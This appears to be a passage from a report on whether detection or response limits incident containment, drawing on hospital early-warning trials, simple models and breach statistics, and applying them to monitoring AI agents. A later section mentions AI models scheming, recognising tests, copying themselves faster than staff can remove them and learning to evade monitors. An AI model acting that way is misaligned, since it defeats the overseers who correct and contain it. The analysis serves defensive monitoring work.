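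The remaining trial, which covered 69,656 patients in Belgium, changed how staff noticed and reported problems. Nurses took standard observations, combined each patient's vital signs into a single score and reported concerns in a fixed format, according to *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)*, a review of such scores. Cardiac arrests were rarer with the system (1.0 per 1,000 patients against 1.3), but they are so uncommon that the data are compatible with anything from a fall of two-thirds to a rise of half.

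Allan and colleagues examined three trials that measured cardiac arrests or survival to discharge. They did not include a randomised trial by Priestley and colleagues. *The impact of changes in intensive care organization on patient outcome* describes that trial, in which nurses from an outreach service taught and supported ward staff around the clock and gave practical help. Fewer patients died in hospital. The trial provides some randomised evidence for outreach, in a form that also strengthened the ward staff.

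The reasons some systems work better than others are less certain. Allan and colleagues report better results where staff call more often and where senior doctors are on the team. But *Emergency critical care* cites a review that found no relationship between who was on the team and how patients fared. The best results in that review came from mature, dedicated teams in hospitals where staff had to call once a patient met the criteria. Both findings suggest that calls matter, but they conflict on who needs to respond. Allan and colleagues make only a weak recommendation that hospitals consider such systems.

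### An algorithm for pancreatic surgery

After surgery to remove part of the pancreas, digestive fluid can leak into the abdomen. Such a leak, called a pancreatic fistula, can cause infection, bleeding and organ failure. The PORSCH trial, reported in *Algorithm-based care versus usual care for the early recognition and management* (Smits, Henry and colleagues, 2022), tested a way of detecting and treating these complications in all 17 Dutch hospitals that did the operation.

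The trial had a stepped-wedge design, in which all the hospitals began with their usual care and then switched to the new method one after another, in random order. At most points in the 22 months, some hospitals had switched and others hadn't, so the researchers could distinguish the effect of the method from a general improvement over time.

From the third to the fourteenth day after surgery, staff entered each patient's temperature, pulse, breathing rate, blood tests and drain fluid into a smartphone app. The app applied fixed rules. A temperature above 38.5°C, for example, was enough for it to recommend a CT scan, even if the patient seemed well. If the scan showed a possible leak, the app advised whether to start antibiotics or have a radiologist insert a drain through the skin, which is easier on the patient than another operation. It also advised when to remove drains. The surgeon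 made the final decision.

The trial's protocol, *Care after pancreatic resection according to an algorithm for early detection* (Smits, Henry and colleagues, 2020), describes two further supports. If staff hadn't entered a patient's data by early afternoon, the researchers contacted them while there was still time for a scan and a drain that day. A panel of surgeons and radiologists was available at any hour to advise on difficult cases.

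| | Usual care (885 patients) | Algorithm (863 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious bleeding, organ failure or death | 14.0% | 8.5% |
| New organ failure | 10.4% | 4.5% |
| Death within 90 days | 5.0% | 2.7% |
| Death among patients with major complications | 15% | 8% |
| Pancreatic fistula | 21% | 28% |
| Patients who had a CT scan | 53% | 65% |
| Median day of first CT scan | 7 | 5 |
| Patients who had another operation | 8% | 5% |

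After adjustment for time and differences between patients, the risk of a serious outcome was 52% lower with the algorithm. The risk of death was 58% lower, but only 67 patients died in total, so the true reduction could be anywhere from 8% to 81%. Staff and patients knew which method was in use, but the committee that judged the main outcomes did not.

Fistulas appeared to become more common, probably because the official definition counts a leak once doctors treat it with a drain or antibiotics, and they now did so more readily. Extra recorded complications can make the failure-to-rescue rate look better, as they did in New South Wales. In this trial, however, the improvement came almost entirely from saving more patients who had major complications, since the number of such patients hardly changed (290 with usual care and 301 with the algorithm) and deaths among all patients fell as well.

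Under usual care, 6.8% of patients died in hospitals with low or medium volume, compared with 4.1% in those with high volume. With the algorithm, the rates were 2.7% and 2.6%. The smaller hospitals had only 28 deaths in all, so the gap may not have closed as completely as it seems. Still, these results suggest that a smaller hospital can rescue patients well without first becoming larger.

*Long-term oncological outcomes following algorithm-based care versus usual care* (Schouten, Prinsze and colleagues, 2026) followed up the 1,090 patients in the trial who had one of four cancers. The risk of death over the following years was 24% lower with the algorithm than with usual care after adjustment for how advanced each cancer was. With less adjustment, it was 15% lower, a reduction that could be due to chance.

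Smits and colleagues did not test the parts of the algorithm separately, so it is hard to tell how much of the benefit came from earlier recognition and how much from better treatment. An earlier Dutch comparison of similar patients allows a rough estimate. Among patients with a fistula, 36% died if surgeons operated again first, compared with 14% of those who had a drain first. In PORSCH, 28 fewer patients had another operation when hospitals used the algorithm. If each of them avoided the 22-point higher risk of death, that would explain about 6 of the 21 fewer deaths. This assumes that all these operations were for fistulas, and some patients may have avoided surgery only because a scan found the leak early. But the choice of treatment alone probably doesn't explain most of the benefit.

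### Trials of automated alerts

Several newer trials change little except the warning. *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) tested a machine-learning model that estimates how worried nurses are about a patient from how often they check on the patient and what they record. The trial randomised 74 hospital units in the United States. In half of them, doctors and nurses saw a green, yellow or red icon beside each patient's name. The rules for escalating care stayed the same in both groups.

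In units with the icon, 0.55% of patients died, compared with 0.95% in the other units. NEJM Journal Watch, a digest of medical research, reports this as one death prevented for every 250 patients. Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by 25%, as would be expected if staff acted sooner. This adds to the doubts about whether MERIT should have counted such transfers as failures.

This is the best evidence that better warnings can save lives without any change to the response, but the effect may be exaggerated for two reasons. Rossetti and colleagues excluded patients who had received an order not to resuscitate before any bad event. If a red icon led doctors to discuss such orders earlier, more dying patients would have been excluded from the group with the icon. The researchers also followed each patient only to the first bad event, so they would not have counted the death of someone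 who had first been moved to intensive care unexpectedly. More transfers could therefore have reduced the number of recorded deaths even if just as many patients died.

A similar trial found no benefit. Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues (2026) showed staff on an 85-bed heart ward a continuously updated estimate of each patient's risk, without requiring any particular response. Across 10,422 hospital visits, serious deterioration and death were no less common with the display. Staff moved 11% of patients into or out of the beds with displays, often because those patients were sicker, which weakened the comparison. The CONCERN icon didn't require a response either, so the difference in results might instead be due to the information displayed, the type of patient or chance.

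A stepped-wedge trial of 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals combined alerts with a clearer response. Software alerted the patient's nurse and doctor to possible sepsis (a dangerous reaction to infection). NEJM Journal Watch reports that staff were trained to respond and were expected to acknowledge the alert. Significantly fewer patients died in hospital within 90 days, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Electronic sepsis screening among patients admitted to hospital wards* (2024).

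An American hospital group sent alerts straight to the rapid-response team, so ward staff did not have to call it. Healthcare Innovation's *RWJBarnabas Health Sees Improvements Using Epic Deterioration Index* reports that the death rate among high-risk patients in 11 hospitals fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. But this was a before-and-after comparison, with the weaknesses described above.

*Effects of Real-Time Automated Clinical Deterioration Alert and Trigger Systems* (Chua, Azimirad and colleagues, 2025) pooled earlier studies of alerts that go to someone beyond the bedside nurse. Cardiac arrests were 40% less common with alerts, but this estimate comes from only two before-and-after studies. Deaths were 20% less common, but the data are compatible with anything from a 38% fall to a 5% rise. The search for studies ended in April 2024, before the CONCERN and Saudi results appeared.

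### Alarm fatigue

More warnings can also make the response worse, because staff who receive many false alarms start to ignore them, a problem known as alarm fatigue. Scientific American reports that some hospital systems send so many sepsis reminders that doctors and nurses disregard them or switch them off. *A single early warning signs (SEWS) system for recognizing clinically deterioration* (Gazmuri, Bieber and colleagues, 2025) raises the same concern about a widely used score of vital signs, and adds that there is no consistent evidence that the score improves outcomes.

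Better models can reduce the burden of false alarms. *MultiCardioNet* cites a review in which staff using simple scores had to examine 7.1 patients to find one who was deteriorating, while staff using statistical models had to examine 4.9. Even with the statistical models, about four in five examinations would be false alarms.

The number of false alarms a hospital should accept depends on the burden each one imposes. In PORSCH, the algorithm led to fewer than 20 extra CT scans for each death avoided, and average hospital costs did not rise, so the extra scans seem clearly worthwhile. But doctors skipped a quarter of the scans that the app recommended. Smits and colleagues point out that investigating a patient who shows no sign of a problem feels wrong to doctors. The CONCERN icon avoids part of the difficulty because it doesn't interrupt anyone, though staff can overlook an icon more easily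 than a phone call.

### Whether response alone was the limit

The CONCERN and Saudi trials are evidence that better warnings can improve survival in hospitals, and therefore that response is not the only limit. This holds even if the true effect of the CONCERN icon is smaller than the published one. But the trials don't show that response is unimportant. The American units had intensive-care beds and doctors who could act on a warning, and the same icon might have no effect in a hospital without them.

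PORSCH had the clearest success, but it improved recognition and treatment together, so its result does not show which one was the limit. Recognition may have been the limit, treatment may have been, or each may be of little use until the other improves. A trial that gave some hospitals only the rules for scans, some only the rules for treatment, and some both would show whether either half works alone.

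The missed calls in MERIT and at Dandenong suggest that the narrower problem is getting staff to call the team. The Dandenong staff had the information but hesitated to go outside the usual chain of command, much like the retailer's night engineer, who had to reach the head of operations before she could stop the agent. This is a weakness in response capacity that a larger or more skilled team wouldn't fix. Britain has tried to address it with Martha's Rule, which allows anyone who is alarmed about a patient, including relatives, to start an urgent review. *Changes in vital signs of hospitalized patients may not identify the need* describes the rule, which Britain adopted after a 13-year-old girl died of sepsis when staff had not acted on her family's concerns.

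## Models of when response is the constraint

Simple mathematical models show which quantities matter in AI incidents and how large each would have to be before response became the binding constraint. They can't settle whether detection or response is the actual constraint, and the hospital trials left the same question open for recognition and treatment.

### Detection and response as a chain

Suppose that staff detect a share d of incidents in time to act, and that they successfully contain a share r of the incidents they detect. If all incidents would do the same harm, and containment prevents all of it, the share of harm that remains is

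H = 1 − d·r.

If staff detect 90% of incidents (d = 0.9) and contain 30% of those they detect (r = 0.3), they stop 27% of incidents and 73% of the harm remains. Raising r to 0.4 would reduce the remaining harm to 64%, while raising d to 1 would reduce it only to 70%. If the values of d and r are swapped, 73% of the harm still remains, but ten extra points of detection reduce it to 64% and ten extra points of response only to 70%. An equal gain prevents more harm at the weaker stage because each extra point of detection reduces harm by r points, since staff contain only that share of newly detected incidents, and each extra point of response reduces it by d points.

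Equal gains in detection and response rarely take the same amount of work, though. Suppose that d is 0.9 and r is 0.3, and that five more points of response would take four weeks while five more points of detection would take one. The response work would remove 4.5 points of harm, or about 1.1 per week, and the detection work would remove 1.5 in one week. Detection would then be the binding constraint even though it is the stronger stage. In general, improving response is the better use of effort only if a point of it takes less than d/r times as much work as a point of detection, which here means less than three times as much. The gains from detection are limited, however, because even perfect detection would leave 70% of the harm if r stayed at 0.3.

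In this formula r includes recognition, since staff are unlikely to contain a problem they have misunderstood. If k is the share of detected incidents that someone understands in time, and s is the share of those that staff then contain, then r = k·s. When k = 0.5 and s = 0.6, r is 0.3, and an extra point of recognition is worth 0.54, an extra point of containment 0.45 and an extra point of detection 0.3. A company that knew only r might buy faster ways to shut agents down when clearer alerts would help more. It could make this mistake after an incident like the Hugging Face breach, which followed weeks of warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

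### Adding time

Whether staff contain an incident depends largely on how long they have. Designers of secure buildings have used this idea for decades. *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A*, a US military handbook, recommends that the barriers around an asset delay an intruder for as long as the guards need to arrive. Only the delay after a sensor first detects the intruder counts, so a fence climbed unnoticed doesn't help. Betts (1990), in *Intrusion Detection Misconception*, points out that detection devices provide no protection by themselves, and advises designers to work out the response time first and then compare it with the delay from the barriers.

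The security writer Winn Schwartau applied the same reasoning to computer networks in the late 1990s, in *Time-based security explained* (1998), and later work. His rule is that a system is secure if

P > D + R,

where P is the time for which the protection holds out against an attacker, D is the time until detection and R is the time the reaction takes. If P is zero, attackers have free access for D + R. In one of his illustrations, software detects an attack in 10 seconds. It then takes two minutes to notify someone, five minutes for that person to reach a computer and two minutes to fix the problem. The attacker has 9 minutes and 10 seconds, and detection accounts for less than 2% of it. Schwartau calls reaction "a completely overlooked component of security". He wants managers to agree in advance what an administrator may do under each kind of alert, which the retailer in the earlier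 example had failed to do.

A 2014 hijacking is an extreme example of slow reaction. A pilot took over an airliner, told ground control that he had done so and landed in Geneva at about six in the morning. The Swiss Air Force sent no escort, because it did not operate before eight on weekdays.

For an AI incident, P is the time an agent needs to do the harm. Suppose an agent starts sending a company's customer files to an outside address at a steady rate. The whole transfer takes ten hours in a slow version of the incident and one minute in a fast one. If detection takes time D and response takes time R, the company loses a share (D + R)/P of the files, up to all of them.

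| Time to detection | Time to respond | Files lost, slow incident | Files lost, fast incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 50 minutes | 10% | 100% |
| None | 50 minutes | 8% | 100% |
| 10 minutes | 25 minutes | 6% | 100% |
| None | 5 minutes | 1% | 100% |
| 10 minutes | 6 seconds (automatic) | 2% | 100% |
| None | 6 seconds (automatic) | Under 0.1% | 10% |

In the slow incident, cutting a minute from detection helps as much as cutting a minute from response. Response is the binding constraint here only if its 50 minutes are easier to shorten than the monitor's ten. Detection could easily be the constraint elsewhere. If staff learned of the transfer from a log they read once a day, they could find out after all the files had gone, when even an instant response would save nothing.

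In the fast incident, by contrast, no realistic improvement in the staff's speed would help. A person has to read the alert, understand it and act, which will usually take more than a minute, so even a perfect monitor would not save any files if staff had to respond. An automatic cut-off helps only if the monitor is fast too. The company could also make P longer, for example by limiting how quickly agents can send data or by holding large transfers until someone approves them. Staff could then respond in time, but legitimate transfers would also be delayed.

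### False alarms and a fixed number of reviewers

An automatic cut-off will sometimes interrupt harmless work. A company that wants people to check each alert first needs enough staff to do it, and when real problems are rare, those staff may spend most of their time on false alarms.

Let b be the share of all events that are real problems (the base rate), d the share of real problems that the monitor flags, and f the share of harmless events that it flags by mistake. Then

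share of alerts that are real = b·d / (b·d + (1 − b)·f).

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies this formula to a small computer network that produces a million log records a day. Axelsson assumes two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so b is 20 in a million. If the monitor flags every intrusion record and only one in 100,000 harmless records, about 66% of its alarms are real. If it flags only 70% of the intrusion records, the figure falls to 58%. But if it flags one in 1,000 harmless records, at most about 2% of its alarms are real, even if it flags every intrusion record.

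Axelsson imagined a single security officer with other duties, and expected that officer to develop alarm fatigue. Studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills suggest that most people stop trusting an alarm if half of its warnings are false. Nobody had run such experiments in computer security at the time, so this part of his argument is less certain than the arithmetic.

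The same calculation works for AI agents. Suppose a company's agents carry out 100,000 tasks a day, ten of which go badly wrong, and four reviewers can each examine 30 alerts a day. The company can choose between two monitors:

| | Cautious monitor | Sensitive monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Real problems flagged | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Harmless tasks flagged | 0.1% | 1% |
| Alerts per day | 107 | 1,009 |
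| Alerts reviewed | 107 | 120 |
| Real problems reviewed | 7 | About 1 |

The sensitive monitor detects more problems, but the reviewers have time for only 12% of its alerts, so they reach only about one of those problems. The company would need 34 reviewers to get through every alert. With the cautious monitor, the reviewers have time to spare, so detection is the constraint and hiring more reviewers would achieve nothing. So r depends on how many alerts the monitor produces as well as on the response team.

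This result assumes that the reviewers pick alerts at random. If the monitor scores each task by how suspicious it looks, the reviewers can start with the highest scores. They would then find at least the same seven problems as before, provided the company made the monitor more sensitive only by lowering the score needed for an alert. Extra sensitivity therefore does harm mainly when the scores are uninformative, when reviewers have to take alerts in the order they arrive, or when the extra false alarms make them careless.

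Delays can also become serious before the reviewers run out of capacity. In the standard formula for a simple queue, the average time from an alert's arrival to the end of its review is 1/(K − A) days, where K is the number of alerts the team can review per day and A is the number that arrive. The formula treats the four reviewers as a single team that works around the clock, with alerts arriving at random. With the cautious monitor, K is 120 and A is 107, so the average is a little under two hours. If A rises by a tenth, to 118, the average becomes 12 hours. An agent that needed six hours to do its damage would usually fail at 107 alerts a day but usually succeed at 118. Above 120 alerts a day, the backlog keeps growing.

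Developers can add automated checks that dismiss false alarms before they reach a person. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes layers of such checks, including probes that read a model's internal activity, an AI reviewer and an AI agent that investigates. If a second check on the sensitive monitor dismissed 95% of the false alarms and kept 90% of the real ones, the four reviewers would receive about 58 alerts a day and could examine all of them, including eight of the ten real problems. A company that seems short of reviewers may therefore do better to improve its monitor, as long as the second check doesn't repeat the monitor's mistakes.

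Another option is to wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* (2008) proposes rules for how long to wait before acting, because acting on every signal is expensive but ignoring signals makes the detection system useless. Waiting adds to R, however, so it suits slow incidents much better than fast ones.

Incentives can also increase the number of alerts. Banks must report suspicious transactions to the authorities, and governments can fine them for failing to report money laundering. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, modelled how excessive fines lead banks to report transactions they find less suspicious, so that the authorities receive more reports but less information. The effect isn't inevitable. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, found that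 Italian banks filed more reports after inspections, and that the increase was not limited to low-quality reports.

### Chains and layers

Detection and response are only part of what keeps people safe. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, describe three defences against a risk that could kill everyone. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience lets enough people survive a global catastrophe to recover. The probability of extinction from a given risk is

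p = c·g·e,

where c is the chance that the risk gets past prevention, g is the chance that it then gets past response, and e is the chance that it then gets past resilience.

Halving any of these three numbers halves p. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend comparing them by how many times a given amount of money could halve each, rather than by how many percentage points it would cut. After a large asteroid has hit the Earth, for example, g is close to 1 and very hard to reduce, so they would spend nothing on "futile responses" and fund prevention (finding and deflecting asteroids) and resilience (securing food production). When every layer has a decent chance of working, each becomes harder to improve as more money goes into it, so a large budget should be split among all of them, though a small one may still be best spent on a single layer.

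Detection is part of their response layer. For harm that spreads step by step, such as an epidemic, they recommend detecting it early and responding faster, with permanent response teams and ready-made plans. They also warn that a catastrophe can disable the response to it, for instance if the instructions for handling a power cut are stored on computers. An AI company could make the same mistake by running its shutdown procedure over a network the agent controls.

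The layers back each other up because extinction requires all of them to fail. Detection and response are a chain because containing an incident requires both of them to succeed. Resilience might save people even if prevention and response were useless, but if r is zero, even a perfect monitor won't contain any incidents. Putting the chain inside the response layer gives g = 1 − d·r, and therefore

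p = c·(1 − d·r)·e.

An equal absolute gain is worth more at the stronger of two layers, but at the weaker of two stages within the chain. Suppose that c is 0.1, d is 0.9 and r is 0.3, so that g is 0.73. Lowering c by five percentage points halves the total risk, while lowering g by five points reduces it by only 7%. Prevention won't necessarily be the better use of money, because cutting a failure rate from 10% to 5% may be much harder than cutting one from 73% to 68%. But halving the risk through response would mean raising r from 0.3 to about 0.71, and perfect detection alone would lower the risk by only 4%.

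Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* analyzes systems whose reliability depends on the efforts of several people. In one of its cases, the weakest link, only the smallest effort counts. If detection and response were a pure case of this, better detection would be worthless as long as response lagged behind. But in the d·r formula, with the same values as before, better detection is still worth a third as much as better response. So even someone who is sure that response is the weaker stage has no reason to stop work on detection, especially if detection is easy to improve.

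*The Weakest Link Fallacy* disputes the idea that security works like a chain, arguing that properly designed systems are over-engineered, as planes and bridges are. This is a fair criticism of the simple model, because a company can build backups into each stage. If r is 0.3 and the company adds a second, independent way of containing incidents that works equally often, r rises to 0.51 and the remaining harm falls from 73% to 54%. Making the two methods independent is difficult, since two engineers who can both stop an agent provide little backup if they rely on the same broken tool.

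### Conditions that may fail for AI

All these calculations treat missed incidents as no worse than detected ones, which is doubtful if an AI system hides what it is doing. The Decoder reports that OpenAI and Apollo Research studied scheming, which is when a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. They tried to train models out of deceptive behaviour but found signs that the models recognised when they were being tested. If so, a monitor that catches 90% of problems in tests may catch far fewer in real use.

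Concealment could change which stage is the constraint. Suppose again that d = 0.9 and r = 0.3, but that each missed incident does h times as much harm as a detected incident that nobody contains. Ten more points of detection would then avoid 0.03·h units of harm, and ten more points of response to the incidents that staff already detect would avoid 0.09. Improving detection therefore avoids more harm if h is greater than 3. Hidden incidents could plausibly be that much worse, because a system that can avoid notice has more time and can attempt more. But such a system would probably also be harder to contain once found. If staff could contain only 10% of the hidden incidents they found, h would have to be greater than 9 for detection to be the better choice.

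Some harm is also permanent. A company can restore deleted records from a backup, but it can't make people forget leaked medical files. Let v be the share of the harm that is already done and irreversible before anyone could act. The remaining harm becomes

H = 1 − (1 − v)·d·r.

If v is 0.8, perfect detection and a perfect response would still leave 80% of the harm. But an extra point of response is still worth d/r times as much as an extra point of detection, because v lowers the value of both by the same proportion. Irreversible harm is therefore mainly a reason to prioritize prevention, not to favor detection over response. The exception is when faster detection or faster response would catch the incident before the irreversible step, which would reduce v.

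Copies create a similar problem. If an AI system has made n copies of itself and staff remove each with probability q, independently of the others, they remove all of them with probability qⁿ. Suppose q is 99% and the number of copies doubles every hour. After three hours there are 8 copies, and staff have a 92% chance of removing every one. After ten hours there are 1,024, and the chance is practically zero. An hour's delay does the same damage whether it occurs in detection or in response. And if a developer has published a model's weights for anyone to download, it can't recall the copies, however quickly it finds a fault.

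However, the d·r formula may also undervalue detection, because the expectation of being caught may deter people from misusing AI systems even when the response to a particular incident fails. Deterrence requires some consequence, but closing an account or prosecuting someone weeks later may be enough, so the response can be much slower than P > D + R would require. It is less clear whether monitoring could deter an AI system. Penalising a model in training for whatever the monitor flags may teach it to evade the monitor while continuing to misbehave.

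Detection can also improve prevention. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes using AI models to find and diagnose failures from how users respond, including failures that nobody thought to test for. With d = 0.9 and r = 0.3, perfect detection would leave 70% of the harm, while raising r to 0.4 would leave 64%. But if what staff learned from the newly detected incidents also made future incidents at least 9% rarer, perfect detection would be the better choice. A reduction of that size seems plausible when the incidents reveal an unknown fault, but much less so when they repeat a familiar one.

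Someone still has to act on what the monitor finds. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model and used the failures to design new tests. Detection made this improvement possible, but OpenAI also had to contain the problem by pausing access and begin remediation by designing the tests. A company with little response capacity would have learned less from the same discovery.

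## Measurements from cybersecurity and software operations

For more than a decade, security firms have published yearly figures on how long it takes to discover and stop computer intrusions. AI incidents have no comparable series, so these figures are the closest available substitute for measurements of both detection and response.

Dwell time is how long an intruder spends in a network before the victim finds out. Time to identify is a similar measure for data breaches, and time to contain runs from identification until the organisation stops the breach. People who run online services also use time to restore service, which runs from the start of a failure until the service works again. Dwell time and time to identify include recognition as well as detection, so three months in which an alert sits unread count the same as three months with no alert.

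### How long breaches last

The Ponemon Institute's yearly study for IBM measures both stages. The latest edition draws on interviews about breaches at 602 organisations in 16 countries, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). The table compares this edition with IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) and the 2016 edition.

| Edition | Days to identify | Days to contain | Share spent on identifying |
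|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 201 | 70 | 74% |
| 2025 | 181 | 60 | 75% |
| 2026 | 183 | 64 | 74% |

Organisations find and contain breaches a little faster than they did ten years ago, but the proportion of time spent on each has hardly changed. They take almost three times as long to find a breach as to contain it, which, taken at face value, is evidence against the idea that response is the limit.

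There are reasons to doubt IBM's figures for how long breaches take to identify and contain. The 2025 edition gives an average of 178 days to identify breaches that began with a denial-of-service attack, which floods a service until it stops working. People usually notice such an attack the same day. The attacks may have hidden thefts that took longer to find, but the people interviewed may also have been giving rough estimates. The ratio of identification time to containment time is between 2.8 and 3.4 for all nine causes that IBM lists, from insiders' mistakes to stolen passwords, which seems too uniform for such different events.

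The response also continues after containment. In 2025, 65% of the organisations had not fully recovered from their breach. Among those that had, 76% needed more than 100 days. If that period began at containment, their response typically took more than 160 days in total, which is close to the 181 days for identification. However, IBM's definition of recovery includes paying fines and regaining customers' confidence, which a better response team could do little to speed up.

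The figures also don't show how much harm each day does. In 2026, breaches that lasted less than 200 days cost $4.32 million on average, and longer ones cost $5.65 million. SecureWorld attributes the difference almost entirely to speed, but a complicated breach will probably take longer and cost more however good the staff are. The comparison combines the time spent on identification and containment, so it can't show whether a day saved on one is worth more than a day saved on the other.

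Mandiant, a Google company that investigates intrusions, reports much shorter times. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives a median dwell time of 14 days for the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. Part of the difference from IBM's 183 days arises because extremely long cases raise a mean but barely affect a median. If nine intruders in ten stayed for 14 days and the tenth for 400, the median would be 14 and the mean 53. The large gap that remains probably comes from the samples, since Mandiant sees intrusions that led someone to call in investigators, while IBM surveys organisations that have had a data breach.

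The two sources also show different trends. Mandiant's median dwell time was 146 days in 2015, according to *M-Trends 2026*, a news digest by Briefly. It has since fallen by about 90%, while IBM's figure has barely changed. Better monitoring may explain some of the fall. Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of Mandiant's 2025 cases, up from 43% in 2024. But ransomware attackers have to reveal themselves to demand payment, so growth in ransomware would shorten dwell time even if detection didn't improve.

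Mandiant's cases suggest that whether detection or response is the constraint depends on the kind of intruder. For spies, who try to stay hidden, it is clearly detection. Their median dwell time was 122 days, and some stayed for almost 400 days by hiding in routers and similar devices that security software doesn't cover. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days, so they could no longer find out how these intruders had got in.

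Among criminals who want money quickly, one group often breaks in and passes the access to another, which carries out the main attack. The median time between the break-in and the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Staff could once leave a minor malware alert for a few hours, but Kutscher now advises them to treat it as a sign that a serious attack is about to follow. Once such an alert has arrived, the outcome depends on whether someone understands it and acts quickly.

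Both publishers sell security services and benefit if customers worry about slow detection or slow response, so their interests don't obviously bias the split between the two stages. There is more reason to doubt IBM's finding that companies making extensive use of AI and automation in security save nearly $2 million per breach, because IBM sells such tools.

### Flaws found faster than people can fix them

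AI has produced the opposite imbalance in the neighbouring task of finding software flaws before attackers use them. In April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic began Project Glasswing, giving about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding such flaws. Anthropic also used the model to scan open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), software security had been limited by how quickly flaws could be found, but by May it was limited by how quickly they could be verified, disclosed and patched.

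Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for the open-source scans, and the security mailing list Openwall (2026) archives some of the earlier totals. Maintainers are the people, often volunteers, who look after a piece of open-source software.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
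| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between these dates Anthropic's models found about 91 possible flaws a day. Anthropic reported 21 a day, and maintainers patched three.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a lower count of 217 fixes, with only 15 added since early September. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, explains that VulnCheck counted entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, while Anthropic's 629 includes every flaw for which a fix has come out, whether or not the maintainer replied to the report. The larger figure is the better measure of repair. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it has an interest in the argument, but its warning about duplicates is fair, since the ledger lists more than 1,600 flaws that someone else had already reported.

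Timing partly explains the low share of patches. Maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and Anthropic had added more than half of the ledger's entries since early September. In May, Anthropic gave the same explanation but also admitted to a "genuine problem". Some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly because they needed time to design patches.

By November, most of the possible flaws had not reached a maintainer. Outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 and confirmed 6,009 as real, but Anthropic had sent maintainers just 1,862 of the reviewed flaws. (It sent another 3,225 reports without review, often because maintainers had asked for them.) Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step". In this report's terms, the AI has made detection easy, and the first bottleneck is recognition.

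Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a data-transfer tool with billions of installations, describes the same bottleneck for teams that receive vulnerability reports. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), he estimates that assessing a report takes hours to days, while the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the problem. He also quotes an example from the company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Having engineers assess them at half an hour each would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan, excluding the cost of any fixes.

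On 5 November, Anthropic's scanning service sent the curl team 45 vulnerability reports in one email. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the team accepted five as vulnerabilities, all minor, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Of the other four, three weren't bugs, and one was so wrong that following its advice would have created the weakness it warned about. The team reached a verdict on all 45 within two weeks but had not yet dealt with 11 of the bugs. Some of the patches included with the reports were almost right, but more often people had to write the fix themselves.

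That email was one of many. For part of October, curl received about ten reports a day, according to Stenberg's weekly letter of 24 October 2026. He rejects the suggestion that maintainers should ignore what AI produces, arguing in *ignore the slop* (2026) that the reports are typically accurate. Instead, curl now handles all but the most serious reports in public so that more people can help. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw before the fix comes out, so the shortage of response capacity has made curl's users a little less safe by the maintainers' own reckoning.

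Repair is much faster when the people who receive the findings have paid staff and control the code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Businesses using another Anthropic model patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, which Anthropic attributes largely to their fixing their own code. The open-source backlog therefore seems to come more from a lack of people than from a general difficulty in repairing software.

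The backlog may also matter less than its size suggests. A flaw does no harm until someone exploits it, and VulnCheck knows of attacks on only two of the 442 published flaws that it credits Anthropic with finding. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports widely used JavaScript projects, paused its security work for almost three weeks in September and October, and Gascón (2026) reports in *Newsletter #017* that no emergency arose. Three weeks without an emergency is weak evidence, however, and attackers with similar models could find the same flaws before maintainers patch them.

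### The outages of November 2026

Hurried repairs can cause further damage. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, failures hit Microsoft's email and office services, American air traffic, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA), among others. The government and the companies found no sign of a cyberattack, though many people suspected one.

The NSA's outage has the clearest link to patching. In October AI had helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web, and organisations rushed to install the fixes. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems, including some at the NSA, did "not come back up" as expected after this patching. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, report that the NSA mentioned only "scheduled routine maintenance". The two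 accounts are compatible if the maintenance was the patching. Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, gives the same explanation for outages at banks, though JPMorgan publicly blamed a software bug.

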